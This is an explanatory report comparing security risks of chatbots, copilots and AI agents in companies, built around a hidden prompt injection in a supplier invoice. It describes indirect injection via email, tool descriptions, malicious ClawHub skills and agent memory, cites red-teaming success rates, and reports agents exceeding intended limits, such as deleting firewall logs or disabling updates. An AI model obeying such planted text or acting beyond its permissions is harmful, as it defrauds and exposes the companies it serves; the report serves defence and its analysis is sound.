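# Security risks of AI agents in companies, compared with chatbots and copilots

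## What chatbots, copilots and agents can read, do and decide

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. Most companies used two simpler kinds of system before agents, first chatbots and then copilots. A chatbot answers questions that a person types and has no standing access to company data or systems. A copilot is an assistant inside workplace software, such as an email program or a code editor. It reads company data with the user's permissions and mostly suggests actions for the user to take.

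Chatbots, copilots and agents normally run on the same kind of large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. They differ in the software around the model, which affects which data can leak, whose identity the system acts under, what it can do without authorisation, and whether anyone can stop it. Product names are a poor guide to these differences. A vendor can sell a search box as an "agent", and a "copilot" may send email by itself, so it is safer to judge a product by its components.

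### What the systems consist of

A language model turns input text into output text. In a plain chatbot, the input is little more than the person's question, or prompt, and the developer's standing instructions. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification scheme for agent platforms, describes early chatbots as having no memory, no tools and no means of acting on the world. Many chatbots have since gained some memory and a web search, but company data still reaches them only when somebody pastes or uploads it.

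A copilot adds retrieval, in which software fetches documents or messages and puts them in the input so the model can use them in its answer. The user no longer chooses everything that goes into the input, and people outside the company may have written some of it.

An agent has still more parts. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. A tool call is a request by the model that the scaffolding carries out, such as a database query, an email or a payment. For a payment, the model writes a line of text with the name of the tool and the details, and only the scaffolding interacts with the payment system.

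To do that, the scaffolding needs credentials, usually an access token, which lets its holder use a service within stated limits and often for a limited time. The token may be based on delegated access, which is permission to act on behalf of a named user within limits, or it may come from a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Many agents also have a memory, where they keep notes between sessions, and a trigger, such as an incoming email or a set time of day, which starts them without anyone typing a prompt.

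The agent runs as a loop:

1. The scaffolding assembles an input from the goal, the standing instructions, the list of available tools and the record of what has happened so far.
2. The model reads this input, plans, and produces either a tool call or a final answer.
3. The scaffolding checks the call against whatever rules the company has set and carries it out with the agent's credentials.
4. The result goes into the input, and the model reads again.

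The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished, when it reaches a limit on steps or spending, or when someone interrupts it. Every result in step 4 is new text, often from outside the company, so a hostile document can enter on any turn. The company can refuse an action in step 3, regardless of what the model has written.

Definitions of an agent differ on whether it must keep its state between interactions. Li and colleagues require this, and also require that the system plans in several steps, calls tools, and acts without approval at each step. Their definition excludes chatbots, which lack tools and lasting state, and retrieval systems, which lack planning and action. Requiring lasting state seems too strict for security purposes, because a payments system that starts afresh with every invoice would not count as an agent but could still empty an account. NIST, NSA and CISA require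 only that the system takes in information and autonomously carries out actions towards a goal.

### One invoice, three systems

Suppose a finance employee receives an email from a regular supplier with an invoice for 18,400 euros. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox has added a sentence in white letters on a white background, which the employee cannot see but software reads like any other text. In it, the attacker writes that the supplier has changed banks and tells the reader to replace the account number, pay today, and attach the current supply contract to the confirmation.

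A prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. This one is indirect because it arrives inside content that the model reads. The model may not follow the instructions, but if it does, the damage depends on the system around it.

With a chatbot, the employee pastes the email into the window and asks for a summary of the payment terms. The pasted text includes the white sentence, so at worst the summary presents the false account number as fact. The chatbot has no access to the company's contracts or supplier records, so it cannot attach a contract or alter a record. An employee who believes the summary must still open the accounting program and type in the number. But the chatbot's provider has received the text of the email.

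With a copilot, the employee doesn't have to paste anything in. When the employee asks which invoices are due this week and requests replies to the suppliers, the copilot retrieves the email, possibly before the employee has opened it, along with the supply contract and earlier correspondence. The attacker's instruction and the confidential contract are then in the same input, so the draft reply may contain both the false account number and the contract terms. A careful employee will catch this before pressing send, but may miss it when in a hurry.

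The accounts-payable agent starts when the email arrives, without anyone prompting it. It looks up the purchase order and finds that the amount matches. In three further tool calls, it changes the supplier's bank details, schedules the payment and sends a confirmation with the contract attached. It runs under a service account whose rights over supplier records and payments may exceed those of the finance employee, while the attacker has no account at the company. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a more privileged program to do what they lack the rights to do themselves. The company may discover the fraud when the real supplier asks to be paid.

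| | Chatbot | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | The text that the employee pastes or uploads | Whatever the employee's permissions open: mailbox, contracts, shared files | Incoming mail, purchase orders, supplier records, the results of its own tool calls |
| Whose account it uses | The employee's account with the chatbot provider; none in company systems | The employee's | A service account, or a named employee's through delegated access |
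| What it can change | Nothing | Drafts, which the employee sends or discards | Supplier records, payments and outgoing mail, as far as its credentials reach |
| How somebody stops it | The employee closes the window | The employee discards the draft; an administrator switches the feature off | An operator halts the run, disables the trigger and revokes the credentials; completed payments need separate recovery |

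Revocation, the last resort in the agent column, means cancelling a credential or permission before it expires. It is needed for agents because their processes are not started from a window, so closing one does not stop them.

The company chose the entries in the agent's column. If the agent's service account could only have read supplier records and placed payments in a queue, the same successful injection would have put an odd payment in the queue for a clerk to reject. That limit would have followed an old security rule called least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task requires.

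### Agency and autonomy

*A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, for public bodies and regulated firms, distinguishes agency from autonomy. Agency is what the organisation permits a system to do, and autonomy is how far the system does it without human approval. The agent with the narrow service account is as autonomous as the one that paid the attacker, because it also starts by itself and runs without supervision, but it has less agency and so can do less damage.

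AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* combines the two into four scopes and illustrates each with the same small task, arranging a meeting:

- Scope 1, no agency: a person asks when the participants are free, and the system searches their calendars and recommends times. It cannot book anything.
- Scope 2, prescribed agency: the system recommends a time and prepares the invitations, which go out after a person has reviewed and approved them.
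- Scope 3, supervised agency: a person asks for the meeting, and the system chooses the time and sends the invitations within the limits of its permissions.
- Scope 4, full agency: nobody asks. The system monitors meeting notes, finds that the participants agreed to meet next week, checks their calendars and sends the invitations.

According to AWS, many organisations struggle most with the boundary between scopes 2 and 3. Some of the differences it lists are matters of degree. A scope 2 system has a fixed set of tools and a simple sequence of steps, while a scope 3 system chooses its tools as it goes and follows branching paths. The deciding factor is human approval. If a system can make even one change without a human explicitly approving that specific action, it belongs in scope 3 or higher.

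Because of the word "any", a system is in scope 3 even if it asks permission for every kind of action except one. A system is also in scope 3 if its user tells it to "deal with this week's invoices" and it pays them without asking again, since the user approved the task but not the individual payments.

On this scale, the copilot in the invoice case is in scope 1 when it only summarises and in scope 2 when it prepares replies. The accounts-payable agent is in scope 4 because an incoming email starts it, and it would be there even with the narrow service account that can only fill a queue. The scope number therefore depends more on who starts and approves the system's actions than on what the system can reach. A scope 4 calendar assistant may be able to do far less harm than a scope 3 agent with access to the bank. AWS regards the risk in scope 1 as limited because the system cannot take direct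 action, but a read-only system with access to the salary files can still disclose salaries. A company that classifies its systems this way would do well to record, next to each scope number, what the system can read and which accounts it holds.

Other scales grade autonomy alone. Li and colleagues use one from the European think tank Interface. It runs from L1, where every action needs an instruction, to L5, where no human oversees the system. They place OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people command from messaging programs such as WhatsApp, as high as L4 because it can break down a complex goal and carry it out from start to finish.

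### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It distinguishes generative AI, which creates text, images or other content for a person to use or act on, from agentic AI, which also connects the model to other software so that the system can plan and act without human intervention. Agents inherit the language model's weaknesses and add new ones, because every tool, data source and memory store gives attackers another way in.

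The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario. One category, privilege risks, comes from access that is too broad. In the agencies' example, which is similar to the invoice case, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The attack doesn't require a hidden instruction in an email, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action in them.

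Design and configuration risks arise from how an organisation sets up the system. For example, a customer-support agent might check its permissions only at start-up and then rely on the stored result. An attacker who has compromised a third-party scheduling component could use that outdated permission to reach account functions, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies' category of behaviour risks includes cases without an attacker. An agent with the goal of keeping a server running might disable security updates, because updates force restarts. In the agencies' main scenario, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no right to delete them.

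Structural risks arise when several agents pass work to one another. A small coordination flaw can make them keep replanning and handing over tasks until computing resources run short. Some agents may then produce false output that others treat as true, and one may pick a malicious tool that feeds instructions back into the system. Accountability risks appear afterwards. If a group of agents wrongly approved a payment and each handled only its own part, nobody may be able to tell from the scattered logs which agent caused the error.

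The categories overlap considerably. In the procurement scenario, for example, other agents trust the compromised one, which is a structural weakness, and the logs are misleading, which is an accountability problem. The list is more useful as a set of review questions than as a way to classify incidents. The scenarios are illustrations, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

At the front of the document, the agencies advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. The accounts-payable agent would fail both the low-risk and the non-sensitive requirements because it moves money and reads contracts.

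Yet the same agencies note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and most of their guidance covers controls that would make little sense for trivial tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity. Before an agent goes into production, they want it tested in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and systems a program can reach. Its access should then be widened gradually. High-impact actions should wait for human approval, and the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. In AWS's terms, the agencies want scope 2 for anything with serious consequences. The restriction to low-risk tasks is probably best read as the default for now. The agencies attribute their caution to immature security practices, evaluation methods and standards,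 and until those improve they ask organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

### OWASP's separate list for agents

Since late 2025, software developers have also had separate lists of security risks for language-model applications and for agents. OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used rankings of software security risks, already had a top ten for applications that use language models. On 10 December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed over more than a year with input from over 100 researchers and practitioners. Steve Wilson, who founded the older list, said it would remain a core resource with regular updates, and that the expanded guidance addresses how agentic systems "behave, interact, and make decisions".

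The project's announcement highlights agent behaviour hijacking, tool misuse and exploitation, and identity and privilege abuse. All three occur in the invoice case. The white sentence makes the agent pay a thief instead of a supplier. The payment tool works as its makers intended but sends the money to the wrong recipient. The service account provides rights that the attacker could not have obtained directly. In a comment that the OWASP GenAI Security Project published with the list, Rock Lambrose of the security firm RockCyber described the change as a shift from preventing bad outputs to preventing failures that cascade across autonomous systems.

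A company that checks an agent only against the older 2025 language-model list may overlook some threats. According to the Five Eyes agencies, that list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, concentrate on weaknesses of the model and so may omit some attacks that only work on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate document includes the agent list in its further reading.

### Where the boundaries blur

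Copilots are the hardest of the three to define, partly because the products keep changing. Microsoft describes its Copilot as evolving from isolated task assistance to "coordinated execution across workflows". According to *The Rise of The Enterprise AI Coworker*, a blog post by the consultancy ClearPeaks, the related product Copilot Cowork can send emails, post messages in Teams and manage calendars, but needs the user's approval for sensitive actions. If it takes its other actions without approval, it is a scope 3 system by AWS's test and therefore an agent, even though it is called a copilot.

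Official classifications have the same difficulty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use. For AI, it plans several control overlays, each of which adds, modifies or removes controls to suit a particular kind of system. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, lists five use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, multiple agents, and controls for developers. On paper, this separates answering from acting. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes generative AI as creating content from user prompts, and agent systems as deciding and acting with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals.

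*NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Campus Technology, 2025) places chatbots under the generative overlay. Copilots could fall under either that overlay or one for agents. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides for a NIST briefing, lists summaries and data analysis for a company's own staff, with retrieval from its proprietary data, under the generative use case, which fairly describes a workplace copilot. But *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (Collins, 2025) reports that NIST's concept paper gives an enterprise copilot that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows as an example of an AI agent system. Such a copilot, working alone, would presumably fall under the single-agent overlay.

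The two placements can both be right. A copilot that summarises contracts only reads and answers, but once it writes to a calendar, it also changes data. In its outline of the predictive overlay, NIST (2026) notes that an organisation with different types of AI can use several overlays together, each with its own set of controls. A company may therefore need a second set of controls when it switches on a new feature in an existing copilot.

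NIST's project has produced little to apply so far. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026. On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). At that time, it listed no draft overlay for assistants or for agents. The name changed because of an executive order of 29 September, not because the systems changed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

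Work on a common vocabulary for attacks is further along. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, including a new index for attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. Until the agent overlays appear, companies that want to use SP 800-53 for an agent must choose and adapt the controls themselves.

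## How text from outside can take control of an AI system

In the invoice case, a sentence in white letters could redirect a payment because a language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's email as one stream of text. The scaffolding can label each part, but nothing in the model enforces a boundary between instructions to obey and material to read. Chatbots, copilots and agents all have this weakness, but an agent takes in text from more places, and an attacker who takes control of one gains more.

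### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to many databases. Suppose a website lets visitors look up a supplier by name and pastes whatever they type into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can turn the lookup into a different command, such as one that prints every supplier's bank details.

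Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The program sends the command with a gap where the name belongs, and passes the name separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so it treats the hostile fragment as a name and finds no matching supplier. This works for every input, including ones nobody has anticipated.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that language models lack the separation between commands and data that databases have. A database executes commands and stores values in different operations. A language model splits all its input into short pieces called tokens and repeatedly predicts the next token from all those before it. Instructions from the developer and from a stranger influence that prediction through the same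 calculation.

Developers mark text from different sources and train models to give the developer's text priority. But the markers are themselves part of the input, and the priority is only a learned tendency. David C thinks such methods impose a distinction between "instruction" and "data" on a technology that doesn't make one, so prompt injection may never be largely eliminated the way SQL injection has been.

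He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the privileged program check whom it is acting for, but they can't make a model reliably tell whose wishes a sentence in its input expresses. He advises assuming that some injections will succeed and estimating the damage as if the attacker had direct access to the system's tools. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

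These attacks do not necessarily succeed most of the time, and their success rates have fallen a long way since 2025. But a company cannot get the same assurance from a trained model as from a parameterised query, which rules out SQL injection altogether. For a model, the company has only the attack success rate measured in whatever tests have been run.

### Ways in, from the prompt to stored memory

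The obvious way to attack a chatbot is through the user's prompt. Testers call this direct injection because the attacker types the text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore the earlier ones. Such attackers get text that the developer wanted to withhold, including any password in the standing instructions, but they can't reach company files that the chatbot can't reach. Pasted text can also carry an injection, as in the invoice case, where the attacker gets the chatbot to give a false answer.

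A copilot retrieves emails and documents by itself, so an attacker can reach it by sending an email or sharing a file, without being the user or persuading the user to paste anything. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where an applicant gains a recommendation by hiding an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview. A more serious risk is that an attacker gains access to the data the user is allowed to read. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in 2025, exposed this data to anyone who could send the user an email. Even a copilot that cannot send messages can leak data. If the surrounding software loads an image or a link preview from an outside address, the request for that address can carry data with it.

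Attackers reach an agent mainly through tool results, which include web pages, files, database records and even error messages. Instructions injected into one result can determine the next tool call, whose result may contain further instructions. The attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested three severe cases: running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that all three often succeeded. Running a program is probably the worst, because the attacker can then work on the computer directly without depending on the model.

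Attackers don't have to choose a victim, because one hostile text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page, according to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Messages from other agents can have the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a browsing task in which the agent could reach only a simulated message board, where messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The older GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

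Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. A model chooses tools using short descriptions of what each one does and which details to supply. When a company connects an outside service, the service's operator writes these descriptions. They are usually included in the model's input on every turn, even if the agent never calls the tools. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed that instructions hidden in one tool's description could make an agent hand over private files from the user's computer. The user may see only the tool's name, and the operator can change the description after the company has approved it. A successful attacker can influence every task while the service is connected, and can misuse other tools that are themselves harmless.

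### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

Unlike descriptions, add-ons can contain program code as well as text. The open-source agent OpenClaw has add-ons called skills, which are folders of written instructions for the model, often with scripts to run. Users share skills on a public marketplace, ClawHub, where in early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish.

In February 2026 the security firm Koi Security reported that it had checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. The skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency price trackers, but their documentation included instructions to first install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and other credentials. One in eight is the share of skills on offer and doesn't show how many people installed them.

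This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches many people through a component that the victims install themselves. It also gets around many of the defenses developers use against prompt injection. A developer can train a model to distrust instructions in an email, but a skill is meant to give the model instructions, and the user has chosen it. Once the malware runs, the model's resistance no longer matters. Companies know the relevant controls from ordinary software, such as a list of approved components, code review and fixed versions, but the reviewer now has to read the plain-language instructions as carefully as the scripts.

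The influence of injected text lasts longest when it enters an agent's memory. For example, a sentence in an email can make the agent save a note, which the scaffolding later adds to the input of a different task. The email may be gone by then. Because the attack persists and takes effect later, an investigator who checks only that day's incoming text may find nothing wrong.

### How often the attacks succeed

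CAISI's hijacking tests, published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack, and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters text containing instructions for a harmful one. The attack counts as a success if the agent completes the harmful task.

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The strongest attack included in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for. The model is now obsolete, but the comparison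 still shows that a low success rate for old attacks can be a poor guide to how well new ones will work.

The security firm Gray Swan then ran a much larger test, a public competition sponsored by the UK institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian and colleagues (2026), reports 464 participants and 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats, or about 3 in 100. Participants saw at once whether an attack had worked and could adjust it. They attacked 13 models, including versions of Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing which was which, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

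CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that models differed sharply in how well they resisted attacks, and that more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on a resistant model also tended to work on less resistant ones, while the reverse was much less likely. An attacker can therefore develop a text against a resistant model and reuse it against companies with less resistant ones.

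Developers now report results on fixed collections of attacks from this competition series. Anthropic's collection has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, with the attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within 15. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts against its newer GPT-6 Astra, on a larger collection of 1,810 attacks.

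The figures don't show that Claude Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. The two tests are probably not equally hard, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on the larger collection and 20.0% on Anthropic's. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the Astra version had its safeguards on. Both collections used fixed attacks, so nobody could adapt them to the model under test.

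Anthropic's other tests come closer to simulating an attacker who adapts. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In the coding and screen-control tests, the safeguards were probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used "auto mode", which adds a separate program, called a classifier, that blocks dangerous tool calls.

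| Where the agent works | How the attacks were prepared | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | An automated attacker practised on earlier models in the same scenarios | 200 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 of 40, 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | An automated attacker practised directly on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 of 14, 1 of 14 |
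| Browser | Professional testers wrote the attacks | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 of 129, 0 of 129 |

Although the coding figure is only 0.56%, the attacker broke a third of the scenarios at least once with 200 attempts. Anthropic notes that the conditions favoured the attacker, since a real one usually doesn't know the exact system and risks detection with every attempt. But the automated attacker in the coding test had practised on older models, and one that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up the public bug bounty in which outsiders would attack the model directly.

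The zero in the browser test led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The 129 scenarios are not a random sample of real situations, and even if they were, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. The zero was also measured on Anthropic's own product with auto mode on. A company that builds its own browser agent on the same model, without equivalent safeguards, should plan for the 3.70% rate.

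The success of these attacks depends as much on the agent's environment as on the model. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A more powerful model is not always more resistant. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and in 0.93% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

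Buyers can't always get injection test results for the kind of agent they plan to use. In a comparison of four developers' safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none. OpenAI has since retired its test from that comparison because recent models scored too well on it.

In OpenAI's internal tests, its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct injection attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Astra reduced these rates to 0.01% and 0.21%. Direct injection, the attack typical of chatbots, was therefore far less successful than indirect injection, which is typical of copilots and agents, at least in OpenAI's own environments. These are success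 rates per test attempt and don't measure how likely a company is to suffer a breach in a given year.

### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker can often try again with almost no effort, for instance by sending another email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 1%, that chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and about 63% after 100. Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk.

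Real attempts are seldom independent, so repeated attacks succeed less often than independent ones would. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% to 80% after 25 attempts at each. Independent attempts at 57% would have taken the rate above 98% after only five. For Opus 5, with a success rate of 0.56% per attempt, 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios broke 13 of them, whereas independent attempts would have broken about 27.

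The main reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only about 43% of scenarios, because repetition doesn't help where the attack never works. Repeating the same text is also a weaker test than trying new text, since only the randomness in the model's output changes.

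An attacker who sees which attempts fail can, however, improve the next one, and the true figure may then exceed the formula's. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests came from such work. Defenders can also notice the failed attempts and block the sender. Because both sides can learn, the 63% is a poor forecast for any particular system, though it is still a reasonable warning about small percentages.

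Because attacks succeed unevenly across workflows, many of a company's workflows may withstand any number of attempts, but one that fails will probably fail again if the attacker reuses the same text. An average over all workflows hides this difference, and an average over kinds of harm hides similar ones. In CAISI's tests, the agent often ran the malicious script, an attack that is both easy and very damaging, but seldom finished stealing files. A company testing its own agent should record results for each workflow and each kind of harm.

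### What training and filters achieve

Developers train models to resist injection by exposing them to hostile text during legitimate tasks and rewarding them for finishing the task without obeying that text. OpenAI generates these attacks automatically and at scale with GPT-Red. Much of the recent improvement probably comes from this kind of work. Anthropic's automated attacker had a success rate of 7.03% against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, compared with 0.56% against Opus 5.

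Training a model to follow instructions also conflicts with training it for security. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer of a recent open model trained it to follow instructions. The developer put requirements such as a length limit in the developer's message in 70% of tasks and in the user's message in the rest. A response earned a reward only if a program found that it met the requirement and a second model judged that it answered the request. Training like this makes a model obey instructions in its input more dependably. Security training must then teach the model to ignore instructions that look much the same but come from an email.

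An agent sometimes should follow instructions in a document, as when an employee says, "Follow the steps in the supplier's manual." Whether a step in the manual is an attack depends on what the employee meant, which may not be clear from the text alone. A model that refused every instruction in a document would be safe from this attack but couldn't do what the employee asked.

OpenAI trains Astra with an automated attacker and measures it with GPT-Red's evaluations, so the 0.21% may partly reflect familiarity with that style of attack. The outside test used Gray Swan's attacks, which people had written in a public competition, and gave a worse result, partly because it allowed 15 attempts per scenario.

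Filters work outside the model. Some mark outside text so the model can more easily treat it as data. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and David C accepts that such marking makes injection harder. He warns against filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Anthropic's probes check for content that resembles an injected instruction, whatever its wording. In coding, they cut successful injection attempts against Opus 5 by about two thirds.

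The probes helped other models less consistently. Attackers succeeded in 11 of the 40 coding scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 with the probes on and 8 with them off, while the share of successful attempts barely changed. The increase may be chance, but it gives no reason to rely on probes to close the remaining gaps. Auto mode did better in the browser test, where its second filter checks what the agent is about to do. Anthropic reasons that an attacker must defeat both layers separately. The two layers may still miss the same attacks, and a patient attacker would look for text that gets past both.

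In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including trained models and filters, with attacks adapted to each one. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Commercial safeguards have improved since, and some are not public, which makes them harder to attack. But a vendor's claim to "stop" prompt injection still deserves suspicion, as David C also advises.

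Training and filters are still worth having because they stop careless attacks and force a serious attacker to make many attempts, which gives the company time to notice. David C therefore recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker who is still refining an injection will probably cause some. However, these defences can't limit the damage from an attempt that gets through.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

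Two well-known rules of thumb assume that an injection will succeed. In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The accounts-payable agent has all three, because it can read the supply contract, reads incoming email, and sends confirmations. If it had lacked any one of them, the attacker could not have used the hidden sentence to obtain the contract.

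The test is easy to apply to a product if the company looks beyond the obvious features. Untrusted content includes email from a regular supplier, because someone else may control the mailbox. Data can leave through a web search or an image that loads from an outside address. Separate products can also meet the test's conditions in combination. For example, an assistant that only reads internal files becomes dangerous when an employee connects it to a tool that fetches web pages.

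But the trifecta covers only the theft of data. The attacker in the invoice case also had the agent change a bank account number and pay the wrong person, for which nothing confidential needed to leave the company. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which the company published in October 2025, covers this as well. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

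- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes the state of something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. Meta would have a person approve its actions or require another reliable check. The accounts-payable agent may then read the invoice and look up the purchase order, but a clerk has to approve the change of bank details and the payment. This arrangement is scope 2 in AWS's classification.

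However, an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Willison objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things is not safe merely because it lacks private data. An agent that reads public comments and edits the company's website could publish a false announcement. The rule also depends on where a session ends. If an agent saves a sentence from an email in its memory on Monday and loads it on Tuesday, Tuesday's session contains untrusted input even though the agent has read no email in that session. A company that applies the rule has to count memory as untrusted unless it knows where every note came from.

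David C cites a stricter principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier may not change its own bank details in the company's records, so an agent that has read the supplier's email could not change them either. This would stop the fraud whatever the model did with the white sentence, but it would also block an honest supplier's change of bank until someone at the company, or a part of the system that has not read the email, confirmed it. Researchers have proposed designs that separate planning from untrusted data in this way.

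## Data exposure: prompts, workplace search and agent memory

Company data can leak without prompt injection. Employees paste confidential text into chatbots, and copilots find files for people who should never have had access to them. Agents have both problems and also store copies of the data in their memory and logs. An attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection may be able to get at everything the system can read, as researchers have shown several times for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

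### Pasted text, personal accounts and shared links

When an employee pastes a supply contract into a chatbot for a summary, the provider receives a copy, and the company's control over that copy depends on the account. The terms of a business account normally limit how long the provider keeps conversations and whether it may train models on them. With a personal account, the consumer terms are between the employee and the provider. The company can't inspect or delete the conversation, and an employee who leaves for a competitor keeps the chat history.

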